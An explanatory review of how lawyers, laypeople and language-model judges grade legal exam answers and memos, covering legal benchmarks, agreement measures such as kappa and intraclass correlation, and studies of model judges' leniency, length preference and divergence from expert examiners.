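# Model Judges, Laypeople and Lawyers as Graders of Legal Answers and Summaries

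## Who grades legal answers, and how is agreement between graders measured?

A legal answer is a text that applies the law to a set of facts, such as a student's exam essay, a memo to a client, or a reply to a tenant who wants to know whether she may withhold rent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now write legal answers and summaries of court decisions. An answer key is little help in checking these texts because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common, so a person or a machine has to grade each one individually.

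Lawyers are the obvious graders. The term covers practising lawyers, law professors, examiners and law graduates. These groups differ enough that it is worth checking who did the grading in each study. A lay rater is a person without legal training who rates legal text. A model judge is a language model that a researcher instructs to grade or compare texts, often ones written by another language model.

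The argument for using model judges or laypeople instead of lawyers rests mainly on the number of answers to grade. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions for comparing models, drawn from law exams at the University of Zurich. It put 2,541 open questions to 35 models, producing about 89,000 answers. At ten minutes each, which is optimistic for a law essay, one lawyer would need more than seven working years to grade them. Each German exam case is even more work to grade. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 32 models write full opinions on 81 public-law cases whose expert solutions average 7,080 words. Model developers also train on graded answers, which adds to the demand for grading.

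Researchers usually let lawyers grade a small sample and a model judge grade the rest, so confidence in the model's grades depends heavily on what the sample can show. For the German benchmark *BenGER* (2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues had a model judge score 13,514 model-written answers, while human reviewers graded 45 solutions to check it. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues paid two licensed Greek lawyers to score five models' answers to 87 bar-exam questions. The lawyers scored the answers on facts, cited articles and analysis, giving 1,305 scores in all.

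### What a lawyer checks

American law students learn to write in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion. The German legal opinion, the *Gutachten*, has much the same four steps: name the question, define what the rule requires, apply that to the facts, and state the result.

In an invented case, a bakery buys an oven, finds a fault and complains to the seller seven weeks later. The sales statute, also invented, requires a buyer to complain "within a reasonable time" after discovering a fault, and in any event within two years of delivery. The issue is whether the bakery complained in time. The rule is the reasonable-time requirement, with two years as the outer limit. The application uses the facts to assess whether seven weeks was reasonable, such as whether the oven failed on the first morning or a technician needed a month to find the cause. The conclusion then answers the issue.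 A lawyer also checks the authority, meaning whether the statute or court decision cited for each statement exists, still applies and supports what the answer claims.

Two competent lawyers can apply the right rule here and reach opposite results, because the word "reasonable" leaves the outcome open. One finds seven weeks too long because a broken oven is hard to miss, while the other finds the delay reasonable because of the technician's month. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A thinly argued solution may still earn fewer points. The examiner also may not punish one mistake twice, so if a candidate makes a mistake early on, the examiner must grade the later steps as if the earlier one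 were correct.

A third answer reads, "The bakery complained in time, because a buyer has two years to complain." It reaches the same result as one of the good answers but gets the law wrong, because it treats the outer limit as the ordinary period. This is a doctrinal error, a mistake about what the law is, which rule governs or what a rule requires. Zubaer and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can hide missing or faulty analysis. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion was "in time" would pass this answer and fail the lawyer who argued well for the other side.

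### How a model judge works

A model judge is a prompt and a small program that sends it to a language model. A researcher writes the grading instructions once, and for each answer the program adds the question, the answer and any supporting material. The program then reads the score from the model's reply, and asks again if the format is wrong. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a general survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), lists the inputs as the text, the mode (score one text or compare several), the criteria and, optionally, a reference. The outputs are a result, an explanation and sometimes advice for improvement.

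The simplest form of model grading uses generic criteria, such as correctness, completeness or clarity, that stay the same for every question. The prompt doesn't state the relevant law, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

In another common form, the judge compares the candidate's text with a reference answer, an expert's solution to the same question. *LEXam* works this way. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training drafted the prompt and revised it until they were satisfied with the grades. Three models then grade each answer and the lowest score counts, which limits the effect of any bias a model may have toward answers from its own family. *GPBam* also uses three models but takes the middle score. Any single reference takes one path to a solution, and a sound answer may take another. The *BenGER* prompt therefore tells the judge to give comparable points to defensible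 alternatives and not to count an error twice, though a model may not follow these instructions.

A task rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to one particular question, often as yes-or-no checks. The judge checks each criterion, and the program adds up the points. Nagl considers these rubrics the most effective way to increase agreement between model judges and human graders, but they take a lot of expert time. For one Chinese benchmark, experts spent about three hours on each question, including its rubric.

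In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Combining many of these choices produces a ranking but no grades, so the top-ranked answer may still be bad. Model judges are also not always consistent. Li and colleagues note that a model may score one text 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side, and that a model that prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C.

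Real systems mix these forms. For example, the *BenGER* judge scores ten general dimensions but is also given the reference solution. Correctness of the result counts for 20 of 100 points, and language and terminology for only 3. The total is converted to the German scale of 0 to 18, where the pass mark is 4.

Here is a short invented prompt with a task rubric for the bakery case:

> Grade the answer against the four criteria. Mark each "yes" or "no" and give a one-sentence reason for the grade. Reply in JSON only.
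>
> 1. Asks whether the complaint came in time (1 point).
> 2. States that the buyer must complain within a reasonable time after discovering the fault (2 points).
> 3. Uses the facts to argue whether seven weeks was reasonable (2 points).
> 4. Draws a conclusion that follows from its own reasoning, whichever side it favors (1 point).
>
> Answer: "The question is whether the bakery complained in time. It did. A buyer has two years to complain about faulty goods, and only seven weeks had passed."

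The output might look like this:

> {"1": "yes", "2": "no", "3": "no", "4": "yes", "reason": "The answer mistakes the two-year outer limit for the ordinary period."}

The program converts this into a score of 2 out of 6. Criterion 4 allows both defensible results and follows the rule against double punishment. Criterion 2 catches the doctrinal error because a lawyer wrote the correct rule into it.

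### Measures of agreement

Studies report the match between two graders in several ways, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

Pearson correlation (*r*) measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation (ρ) does the same with ranks in place of grades, so it measures only how closely the graders agree on the order of the answers. Mean absolute error is the average difference, in points, between the two grades given to each answer.

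Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If two graders with the same pass rates agree on 84%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) extends this to grades on a scale and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

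The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from the answers rather than from the graders. An ICC of 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. Researchers report the ICC either for a single grader or for the average of a panel. The panel figure is normally higher because averaging partly cancels out individual graders' quirks, so the two figures are not comparable.

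These measures can give very different results, for example when a grader gives every answer exactly three points more than the lawyer does on the German scale, where 4 points are a pass.

| Answer | Lawyer | Grader | Lawyer's decision | Grader's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | fail | pass |
| B | 3 | 6 | fail | pass |
| C | 5 | 8 | pass | pass |
| D | 8 | 11 | pass | pass |
| E | 12 | 15 | pass | pass |

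Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 1. QWK is 0.77 and the single-grader ICC is 0.81, which would count as good results in many papers. Yet the grader passes both answers that the lawyer failed. Kappa on the pass decision is 0, because a grader who passes everything agrees with the lawyer only as often as expected by chance. The mean absolute error of 3 makes the problem visible. Nagl points out that scoring too high in this way doesn't harm a ranking but is decisive when answers must pass or fail.

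Something close to this happens in practice. Nagl and colleagues ran six model judges on *BenGER*, and the lenient ones gave model-written solutions between 6 and 18 points out of 100 more than the human reviewers did. Pass rates moved with the strictness of the judge. The ranking of the twelve systems hardly moved: each of the five alternative judges reproduced the main judge's order with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 or more. (That is agreement among model judges, which may all be wrong together.)

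The last figure also shows system-level agreement, which is agreement on the ranking of the systems that wrote the texts. Item-level agreement, which is agreement on the score of each text, is harder to reach. A judge that overrates one answer and underrates the next can still get a system's average exactly right. An accurate average may be enough for a law firm choosing between two products, but not for a client who relies on one particular answer.

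These numbers don't settle whether a model judge can replace a lawyer, because lawyers also disagree with one another, sometimes by several points on the same essay. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for this question. It requires at least three human graders and some 50 to 100 texts. For example, three lawyers might give an answer 6, 7 and 11 points, and the model judge might give it 8. When the test leaves out the lawyer who gave 11, the judge wins against that lawyer on this answer, because 8 is closer than 11 to the remaining scores of 6 and 7. The test repeats this comparison for every answer and every lawyer, and counts a tie as a win for both sides.

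The judge can beat a human grader even with a somewhat lower share of wins. Because human grading costs more, the test subtracts an allowance from the human's share: 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a lawyer is at least as close as the judge on 75% of answers, and the judge is at least as close as the lawyer on 60%. The 15-point gap is within the expert allowance, so the judge beats that lawyer if there are enough answers for statistical significance. A judge that beats at least half of the lawyers passes. Lawyers may not expect the allowance to be larger for more expensive graders. Calderon and colleagues suggest a threshold higher than one half for high-stakes fields.

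The original test requires the same people to grade every text, which busy lawyers seldom do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version replaces one human grade per text with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. They advise against using it where human agreement is below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale, because there is then too little agreement for a model to preserve.

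Both tests measure a judge against the shared view of the human graders. Calderon and colleagues prove that for numerical grades the ideal judge predicts the average human grade. If three lawyers all miss that a statute has lapsed, a model judge that also misses it will do better on the test than one that detects it.

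## How far do lawyers agree with one another?

Lawyers who grade the same essay agree only moderately, so a substitute grader can't be held to perfect agreement with them. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) put the same one-hour question into the contracts finals of 16 American law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. For a 1968 study by the same pair, in which 17 professors graded without a scoring guide, Nagl reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The first figure means that differences between the essays accounted for only 58% of the variation in single professors' grades.

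The professors did agree somewhat on what makes a good answer. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) compared the features of 79 contracts essays with their grades. Essays tended to get higher grades if they discussed major rather than minor issues and if they argued both sides.

German graders also disagree. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024, roughly "every grader, a different grade"), Hufeld collected 230 grades for 15 student answers to one administrative-law mock exam in Munich. Each of the 23 graders graded ten answers, so every answer received 15 or 16 grades. All but one had a law doctorate, were working on one or had done well in a state exam. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and Hufeld asked them to grade as they normally would. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on a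 scale of 0 to 18.

That gap overstates how much two graders typically disagree, because the distance between the extremes grows with the number of graders. If the grades for a script follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 grades lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. The standard deviation would then be about 1.85 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average. Under the same assumption, 41% of grades would fall within one point of the script's average, close to Hufeld's own estimate of 42%. A two-point difference can still turn a fail at 3 into a pass at 5. Hufeld didn't require grading experience, because universities routinely hire first-time graders for beginners' exams. More experienced examiners might agree more closely.

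### One lawyer and a panel are different yardsticks

The two figures for the American professors, 0.58 and 0.96, are for the same group, and the Spearman-Brown formula relates them.

Suppose each grade is the sum of two parts. One is *T*, the grade that the answer would get on average from all lawyers of this kind. The other is the individual grader's deviation from *T*. Call the variance of *T* across answers *V*, and the variance of the deviations *E*. In these terms, the ICC of a single grader, also called the grader's reliability, is:

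r = V / (V + E)

Now average the grades of *k* lawyers. *T* stays the same, but the deviations partly cancel out. If they are independent, their variance falls to E/k, so the reliability of the average is:

R = V / (V + E/k) = kV / (kV + E)

Setting the total variance V + E to 1 makes V equal to r and E equal to 1 − r. Substituting these gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

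For 17 professors with a single-grader reliability of 0.58, this is 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96, which matches the reported figure.

Averaging only removes deviations that differ from one lawyer to the next. If all 17 professors overrate long essays, that preference is part of *T*, and their average contains as much of it as a single grade does. High reliability therefore means that another panel of the same kind would give similar grades, but those grades could still be wrong about the law.

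The reliability of a reference also limits how closely any other grader can match it. A perfect judge would give every answer exactly *T*, but its correlation with the reference would still be below 1, because the reference contains deviations that nobody could predict from the answer. If the reference has reliability *R*, that correlation is √*R*. If a judge's grades have a lower correlation *c* with *T*, their expected correlation with the reference is *c* × √*R*, provided that the judge's errors are unrelated to those of the reference.

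By the same rule, an ordinary lawyer from outside the panel would correlate with *T* at √0.58, or 0.76. The table applies this to references of three sizes.

| Lawyers in the reference | Reliability of the reference | Highest expected correlation | Correlation of one further lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

A model judge that reached a correlation of 0.70 with a single professor would do better than a colleague and come close to the maximum. The same correlation with the average of 17 professors would be slightly worse than a typical professor's and far below the maximum. A correlation with "expert grades" therefore means little unless the study also reports how many experts graded each answer and how well they agreed. For *BenGER*, where Nagl reports a single-reviewer ICC of 0.63, the maximum correlation is 0.79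 with one reviewer and 0.91 with the average of three.

A model judge's correlation with a lawyer's grades can exceed these limits. If a researcher tunes the prompt on one lawyer's grades, the judge may reproduce that lawyer's habits, which can push the correlation above the limit without improving the judge's grasp of the law. In a small sample, the correlation can also exceed the limit by chance. The true limit may itself be somewhat higher than the one in the table, because some versions of the ICC count it as disagreement when one grader is consistently stricter than another, and a correlation does not.

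### Scores against pairwise choices

Some of the disagreement may come from the grading method. Giving a long memo a numerical score is hard, and choosing the better of two memos may be easier. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 American attorneys who had a median of ten years' experience.

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included outlining a reply brief and drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels, following prompts for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. For each task, an attorney either scored one answer from each level against an expert's rubric for that task or compared the three in pairs. The attorneys gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

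Pooled over all attorneys, the pairwise choices had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. Choosing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

The 0.91 comes from pooling the attorneys' choices, and individual attorneys were much less reliable. A single choice favored the higher level only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the rubric scores put the higher level first 54% of the time. Pooling helps for the same reason that a panel of professors is more reliable than one. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task, and if 17 people are independently right two times out of three, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

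Pooling could not fix the rubric scores, because they barely reflected what the prompts had changed. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. They concede that different rubrics might have worked better. Unlike a bare preference, rubrics also show why an answer lost points.

A model judge showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's ranking of the three levels correlated with the attorneys' ranking at 0.38 when both compared pairs and at 0.20 when both used rubrics. Its correlation with the intended order was 0.42 with pairs and −0.25 with rubrics. The rubric correlation was negative because GPT-5.4 took more penalty points off the "excellent" answers than off the others, which outweighed the extra points it gave them. All eight models in a wider test also matched the intended order better when comparing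 pairs than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89% of the time, far more often than the attorneys did.

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a program that only counted words would have beaten all the attorneys and all the models. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better grader than an attorney. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again, after a model had rewritten the lower-level answer to be longer than the "excellent" one. They chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss is associated with length. This isn't necessarily bias, since a longer answer may cover more and the rewritten answers may have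 been better in substance.

A more basic limit is that the intended order records what the prompt asked for, not whether the law in each answer was right. One lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method, but an individual "excellent" answer may still contain a doctrinal error, and an attorney who marks it down for that counts as wrong. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended answer only 56% of the time, against 74% for those with four to seven years. They may be worse at the task, or they may have had a different view of good work from the one in the prompt. The prompt also raised all six qualities together, while real legal work is often thorough but unclear, or clear but shallow. The study is therefore good evidence that pairwise choices recover an overall ranking more cheaply, but weak evidence that lawyers catch legal errors when making those choices.

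### Where the grading rules are silent

Pooling grades works when most graders tend to be right and their errors differ. It is less clearly appropriate when two lawyers disagree for good reasons. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) found such a case in a mock Thai bar exam, in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*.

Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnership and company law, with official solutions. Each then graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, without first calibrating their standards. A panel of 26 model judges also graded these answers, using the same questions, official solutions and grading regulation as the examiners.

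The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. Most of the difference came from three answers to one question. Without them, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

Part of that question was whether a supplier of refrigerators could demand payment from a company. The official solution relied on a good-faith exception in Section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code. The three candidates reached the right result but argued from the general rule in Section 1023 and never named the exception. Under the regulation, a correct result earns 0 to 1 points with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, with bands in between. It has no rule for placing an answer that leaves out the decisive provision. One examiner gave very little credit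 because of the omission. The other two gave much more because they found the substance of the exception in the argument, even without its section number.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average of the three | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

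Each model in the table mentioned the omission in its reasons and named Section 1023/1, but treated it as less serious than examiner A did. Of the 26 model judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these answers, in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between that range and the strict examiner's grades. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with 5.5, 1 and 0.5 points, and its grades on the other answers were erratic. None of the 26 consistently reproduced the strict reading, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider it as compatible with the regulation as the lenient one.

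More capable models were no closer to it. Eight of the 26 models had also taken the exam, and examiners graded their answers without knowing that a machine had written them. The two best scored 20 points out of 30 each, and the worst scored 8. As judges, all three sided with the lenient examiners.

The study is small. The "majority" is two people, and another panel of three might have had two strict examiners. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Agreement among the three leading models fell to an alpha of 0.47 when the researchers withheld the official solution. Still, the result shows how a model judge can look more reliable than the examiners by leaving out one of their views.

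Developers make this more likely when they choose a judge in the usual way, by picking the model that agrees best with a panel's average. They will tend to reject a model that grades like the strict examiner. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge predicts the average human grade. By that standard, the ideal grade for the first answer would be 5.3, which no examiner gave and which fits neither reading of the rules. Two of the three leading models gave 5.5.

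### Noise or legal difference?

Some disagreement is plainly noise that has nothing to do with the law. Nagl cites studies in which more legible handwriting received higher grades, and others in which graders moved toward a grade they had already seen. Averaging several graders' scores is a good way to reduce this noise, but it doesn't correct a preference they all share. Exam authorities also have graders practice on the same scripts, and they mix in scripts with known scores to catch graders who have become stricter or more lenient.

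The strict Thai examiner, Examiner A, doesn't fit this description. Examiner A gave low grades to all three answers with the same omission, explained why, and mostly agreed with the other two examiners elsewhere. Averaging the three examiners' grades hides the question of whether the rules require a candidate to name the decisive provision.

According to Nagl, German courts fully enforce the ban on marking defensible answers wrong, but they are much more reluctant to overrule an examiner's view of how persuasive or well structured an answer is. Examiners may also set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every script. A consistently strict grader can therefore lower measured agreement without breaking the law. Under these rules, the Thai split would probably be legitimate, because all three examiners accepted the result and differed only over how much credit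 the reasoning deserved.

But the majority is sometimes wrong, for instance when only one of three graders notices that a statute has lapsed. In that case, the grades alone would look much like those in the Thai table. Hufeld asked his graders for grades but gave no instructions on how to explain them, so readers can't tell how much of the 6.47-point gap comes from carelessness, strictness or different views of the law.

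To separate these, a study needs to collect the graders' reasons and have them discuss the answers they disagree on. The lawyers can then correct outright mistakes and record more than one acceptable grade where the rules allow it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose testing model judges against each legitimate reading instead of against a single average. A judge could then pass by giving the first Thai answer a 1 or a 7, but would have to justify giving it a 5.5.

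## Do model judges agree with lawyers about legal answers?

When given an expert's solution to compare against, the best model judges agree with a panel of lawyers on exam answers about as closely as another lawyer would. This finding is based on 95 answers from two studies. It doesn't hold for every kind of legal text, and some of the agreement may have little to do with the law.

### Grading against an expert's solution

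To check the *LEXam* grades, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts grade 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10. All three were coauthors of the study, held a Swiss master's degree in law, and had finished or were working on a doctorate. The answers, 37 in German and 13 in English, covered 32 fields of law. They came from models of varying quality, including some deliberately weak ones.

The experts scored each answer by how closely it matched the professor's model solution. An answer with about half of the relevant content got 5 points. Experts deducted points for wrong or misleading statements in proportion to their severity, but not for sound additions. The model judges used the same solutions and similar instructions, which the experts had also seen. Neither the experts nor the models had to work out the law from scratch, so the study tests whether a model compares an answer with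 a solution the way a lawyer does.

The experts' grades had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was only 0.49. The gap between the correlation and the QWK suggests that some experts were stricter than others or used the scale differently.

Fan and colleagues then ran the alternative annotator test on their panel of model judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B), with no allowance for the panel being cheaper than the experts. The panel won 36 to 14 against one expert, 34 to 16 against another and 37 to 13 against the third.

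That is an average win rate of 71%, and even a perfect judge might not do much better. Suppose each expert's grade is a shared grade plus a random error, and a perfect judge gives exactly the shared grade. Call the left-out expert's error *b* and the average error of the other two *a*. The perfect judge's grade differs from the average of the other two by |a|, and the left-out expert's grade differs from it by |b − a|. The judge wins when |a| < |b − a|, which is the same as b(b − 2a) > 0. If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, this happens about 70% of the time.

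By this estimate, the panel predicted the experts' shared grade about as well as anyone could. The panel could predict that grade better than a single expert without knowing more law, because a single expert's grade contains random error that a good prediction of the average leaves out. Differences in strictness between the experts give a grade near the middle a further advantage.

The result probably flatters the panel a little, because Fan and colleagues tried twelve judges and combinations on the same 50 answers before settling on this one. The single models varied widely:

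| Judge | Average win rate against an expert |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% |
| Panel of three, lowest score | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% |
| Every answer gets 4 points | 51% |

The last row is a baseline that ignores the answers. About half the time, its score is as close to two of the experts' scores as the third expert's is, because the experts differ so much that a middling guess often does as well. It still fails the test, which requires a statistically significant win. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B also fail on their own, even with an allowance of 0.15, yet both belong to the panel that passes. Taking the panel's lowest score probably helps by correcting leniency. GPT-4o graded 1.19 points above the experts' average, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly stricter than the experts.

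Correlations lead to a similar conclusion. If a single expert's reliability is 0.70, another expert's expected correlation with the average of the three is 0.78, and the maximum for any grader is 0.94. Four individual models reached 0.72 to 0.84 on the German answers and 0.88 to 0.94 on the English ones, though 13 answers are too few to show that the models grade better in English.

The *BenGER* check used longer answers, which were full solutions to exam cases with a two-hour limit for human participants. For each of 15 cases, Nagl and colleagues chose one solution by a person without AI, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five, whom the study describes as domain experts, graded each solution blind with the same rubric as the model judge.

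The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the three reviewers' average scores. A fourth reviewer would be expected to reach about 0.73, and the maximum is 0.91. The judge's average score was 0.01 points lower than the reviewers' on a 100-point scale.

Single grades were much less accurate. The judge missed the reviewers' average by 2.7 German grade points, enough to turn a 6 into a fail. On the decision to pass or fail, kappa was 0.60. The reviewers also differed from each other, with the highest and lowest of their three grades 5.2 points apart on average. If their grades follow a bell curve, another reviewer would miss the average of the three by about 2.8 points, nearly the same as the judge.

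METEOR, an automatic score that measures how many words a text shares with a reference, came close to the judge's result. It correlated at about 0.72 with the reviewers' average on the same 45 solutions, compared with 0.76 for the judge. German exam solutions follow a fixed scheme and cite the same statutes, so a good one tends to share many words with the reference. The judge's correlation is therefore weak evidence that it follows the legal argument. Nagl and colleagues do show that the judge doesn't simply reward overlap, since it gave solutions with many shared words lower scores than the reviewers did.

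The judge's estimate of the difference between groups was also close to the blind reviewers'. Across all 220 solutions by people, the judge scored those written with access to AI 15.7 points higher out of 100 than those written without it. The reviewers, who saw only the validation sample, put the gap at about 14 points.

### Answers by people and answers by models

A model judge that is reliable on students' essays may not be reliable on answers by other models. In *BenGER*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers' scores was 0.76 for solutions by people, with or without AI, and 0.64 for solutions by language models. Agreement on whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. In the alternative annotator test, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on solutions by people and none on solutions by models.

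This would be a serious problem for benchmarks, which mostly grade models, but the sample is too small to establish it. With 15 model-written solutions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Each reviewer graded only about nine of them, so the judge would have to win on nearly every one to beat a reviewer with statistical confidence. The positive result, on solutions written by people, is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers the judge beats runs from 15% to 95%, and Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction rather than an established finding.

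The drop is evidence against the common worry that model judges favor answers from models like themselves, because it appeared with all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested, whichever company made them.

Fan and colleagues found the opposite. When they tried model judges on answers by people, their experts found that the judges' scores matched their own less well than on answers by models. One likely reason is that law students write briefly under time pressure, while the *LEXam* prompt was tuned on the longer, fuller answers of models. The report gives no figures for this trial, so it doesn't settle the question either. Until a larger study does, a judge's agreement with experts on answers by models is poor evidence that it will agree with them on answers by people, and vice versa.

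### When professors choose between two answers

The results so far depend on a reference answer. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts which of two answers they preferred, without using a reference answer.

Sixteen contracts professors from 14 American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, took part. They wrote questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. One was whether an offer expires when the other side makes a counteroffer. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending at most about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible.

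Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, two Google systems, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could draw on the casebook. Both were told to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it, a range taken from the professors' sample answers. The professors then made 2,918 blind choices between two answers, each time picking the one they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers.

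The 16 graders chose the model's answer over a colleague's 75.33% of the time. All of them preferred the models overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. The preference was about as strong for hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to new facts, as for questions about what a court decided.

The professors were more likely to favor the models' answers than answers written by professors, and less likely to flag them as harmful to learning. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers. The rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

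None of this measures correctness directly, and the study did not separately check whether each answer stated the law correctly. The instructions named doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, but told the professors to go with their overall judgment. A doctrinal error that a professor missed affected neither the choice nor the flag. The professors would probably have caught any gross errors, since they were specialists judging basic points of their own subject and had labeled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. The time limit also matters, because an answer written in three minutes fairly represents what a professor would say in office hours, but not what the professor knows.

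Salinas and colleagues tested whether writing style could explain the preference. For each answer, they measured seven features that a program can count without understanding the content, then used the differences between the two answers to predict the professors' choices. Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read by a standard formula did worse, as did those with more questions and other teaching aids. The remaining features, including confident tone and the number of legal references, made no significant difference.

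The models won more often than these features predicted, so Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains part of the advantage. That is plausible, but the unexplained part also includes the effect of any aspect of style the seven features miss. For example, word counts don't measure whether an answer opens with the point the student was confused about or gets to it in the last sentence.

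The study also claims that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a calculated minimum. For each pair of answers, this minimum is |1 − 2p|, where *p* is the share of professors who chose the model's answer. But the observed agreement can't fall below this minimum, so exceeding it is no evidence of a shared standard. If four professors split two against two, the minimum is 0, but two of the six possible pairings of professors (33%) still agree. If they split three against one, the minimum and the observed agreement are both 50%.

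Chance agreement is a better comparison. Two professors who each independently choose Gemini's answer 76% of the time will agree on about 63% of pairs. The observed agreement for Gemini's answers was about 65% for hypotheticals and for questions on doctrine, 68% for questions on a case or code, and 77% for questions on policy. The professors clearly shared a preference for Gemini's answers, but except on policy, they agreed only slightly more than this preference alone would produce. They therefore had little common view, outside policy questions, of which of their colleagues' answers were better than Gemini's.

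### A judge that always picks the model

In the same study, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, as a judge to rank nine more systems without asking the professors for thousands more choices. They prompted it to act as an experienced contracts professor and to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness about equally.

They first checked Maverick against the professors on 754 pairs of answers. For each professor, they took the majority vote of the other professors, dropped ties, and counted how often that professor and Maverick each matched it. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the best-aligned professor did, and more often than most of the professors.

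The study doesn't report how well a much simpler rule would do, that of always picking a model's answer over a person's. On pairs with one answer of each kind, this rule would match an individual professor's choice 75% of the time, because the professors chose the model's answer that often.

It would match a majority even more often. The 2,918 choices amount to just under four per pair, so removing one leaves a "majority" of about three people. Suppose each professor independently chooses the model's answer with a probability of 0.75. The chance that at least two out of three do so is:

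0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The rule would therefore match the majority 84% of the time, while a fourth professor with the same tendency would match the majority 67% of the time (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16). The rule would look more reliable than the professors, even though it requires no legal knowledge and could be applied without reading the answers if their authors were known.

The real difference would probably be smaller, because the professors' choices were not fully independent. Some pairs also compared answers from two models, and the rule doesn't apply to those. Still, Maverick could match the majority as well as the best professor did with little more than a preference for model-written text. It wasn't told who had written the answers, but it may recognize the models' style or simply favor it.

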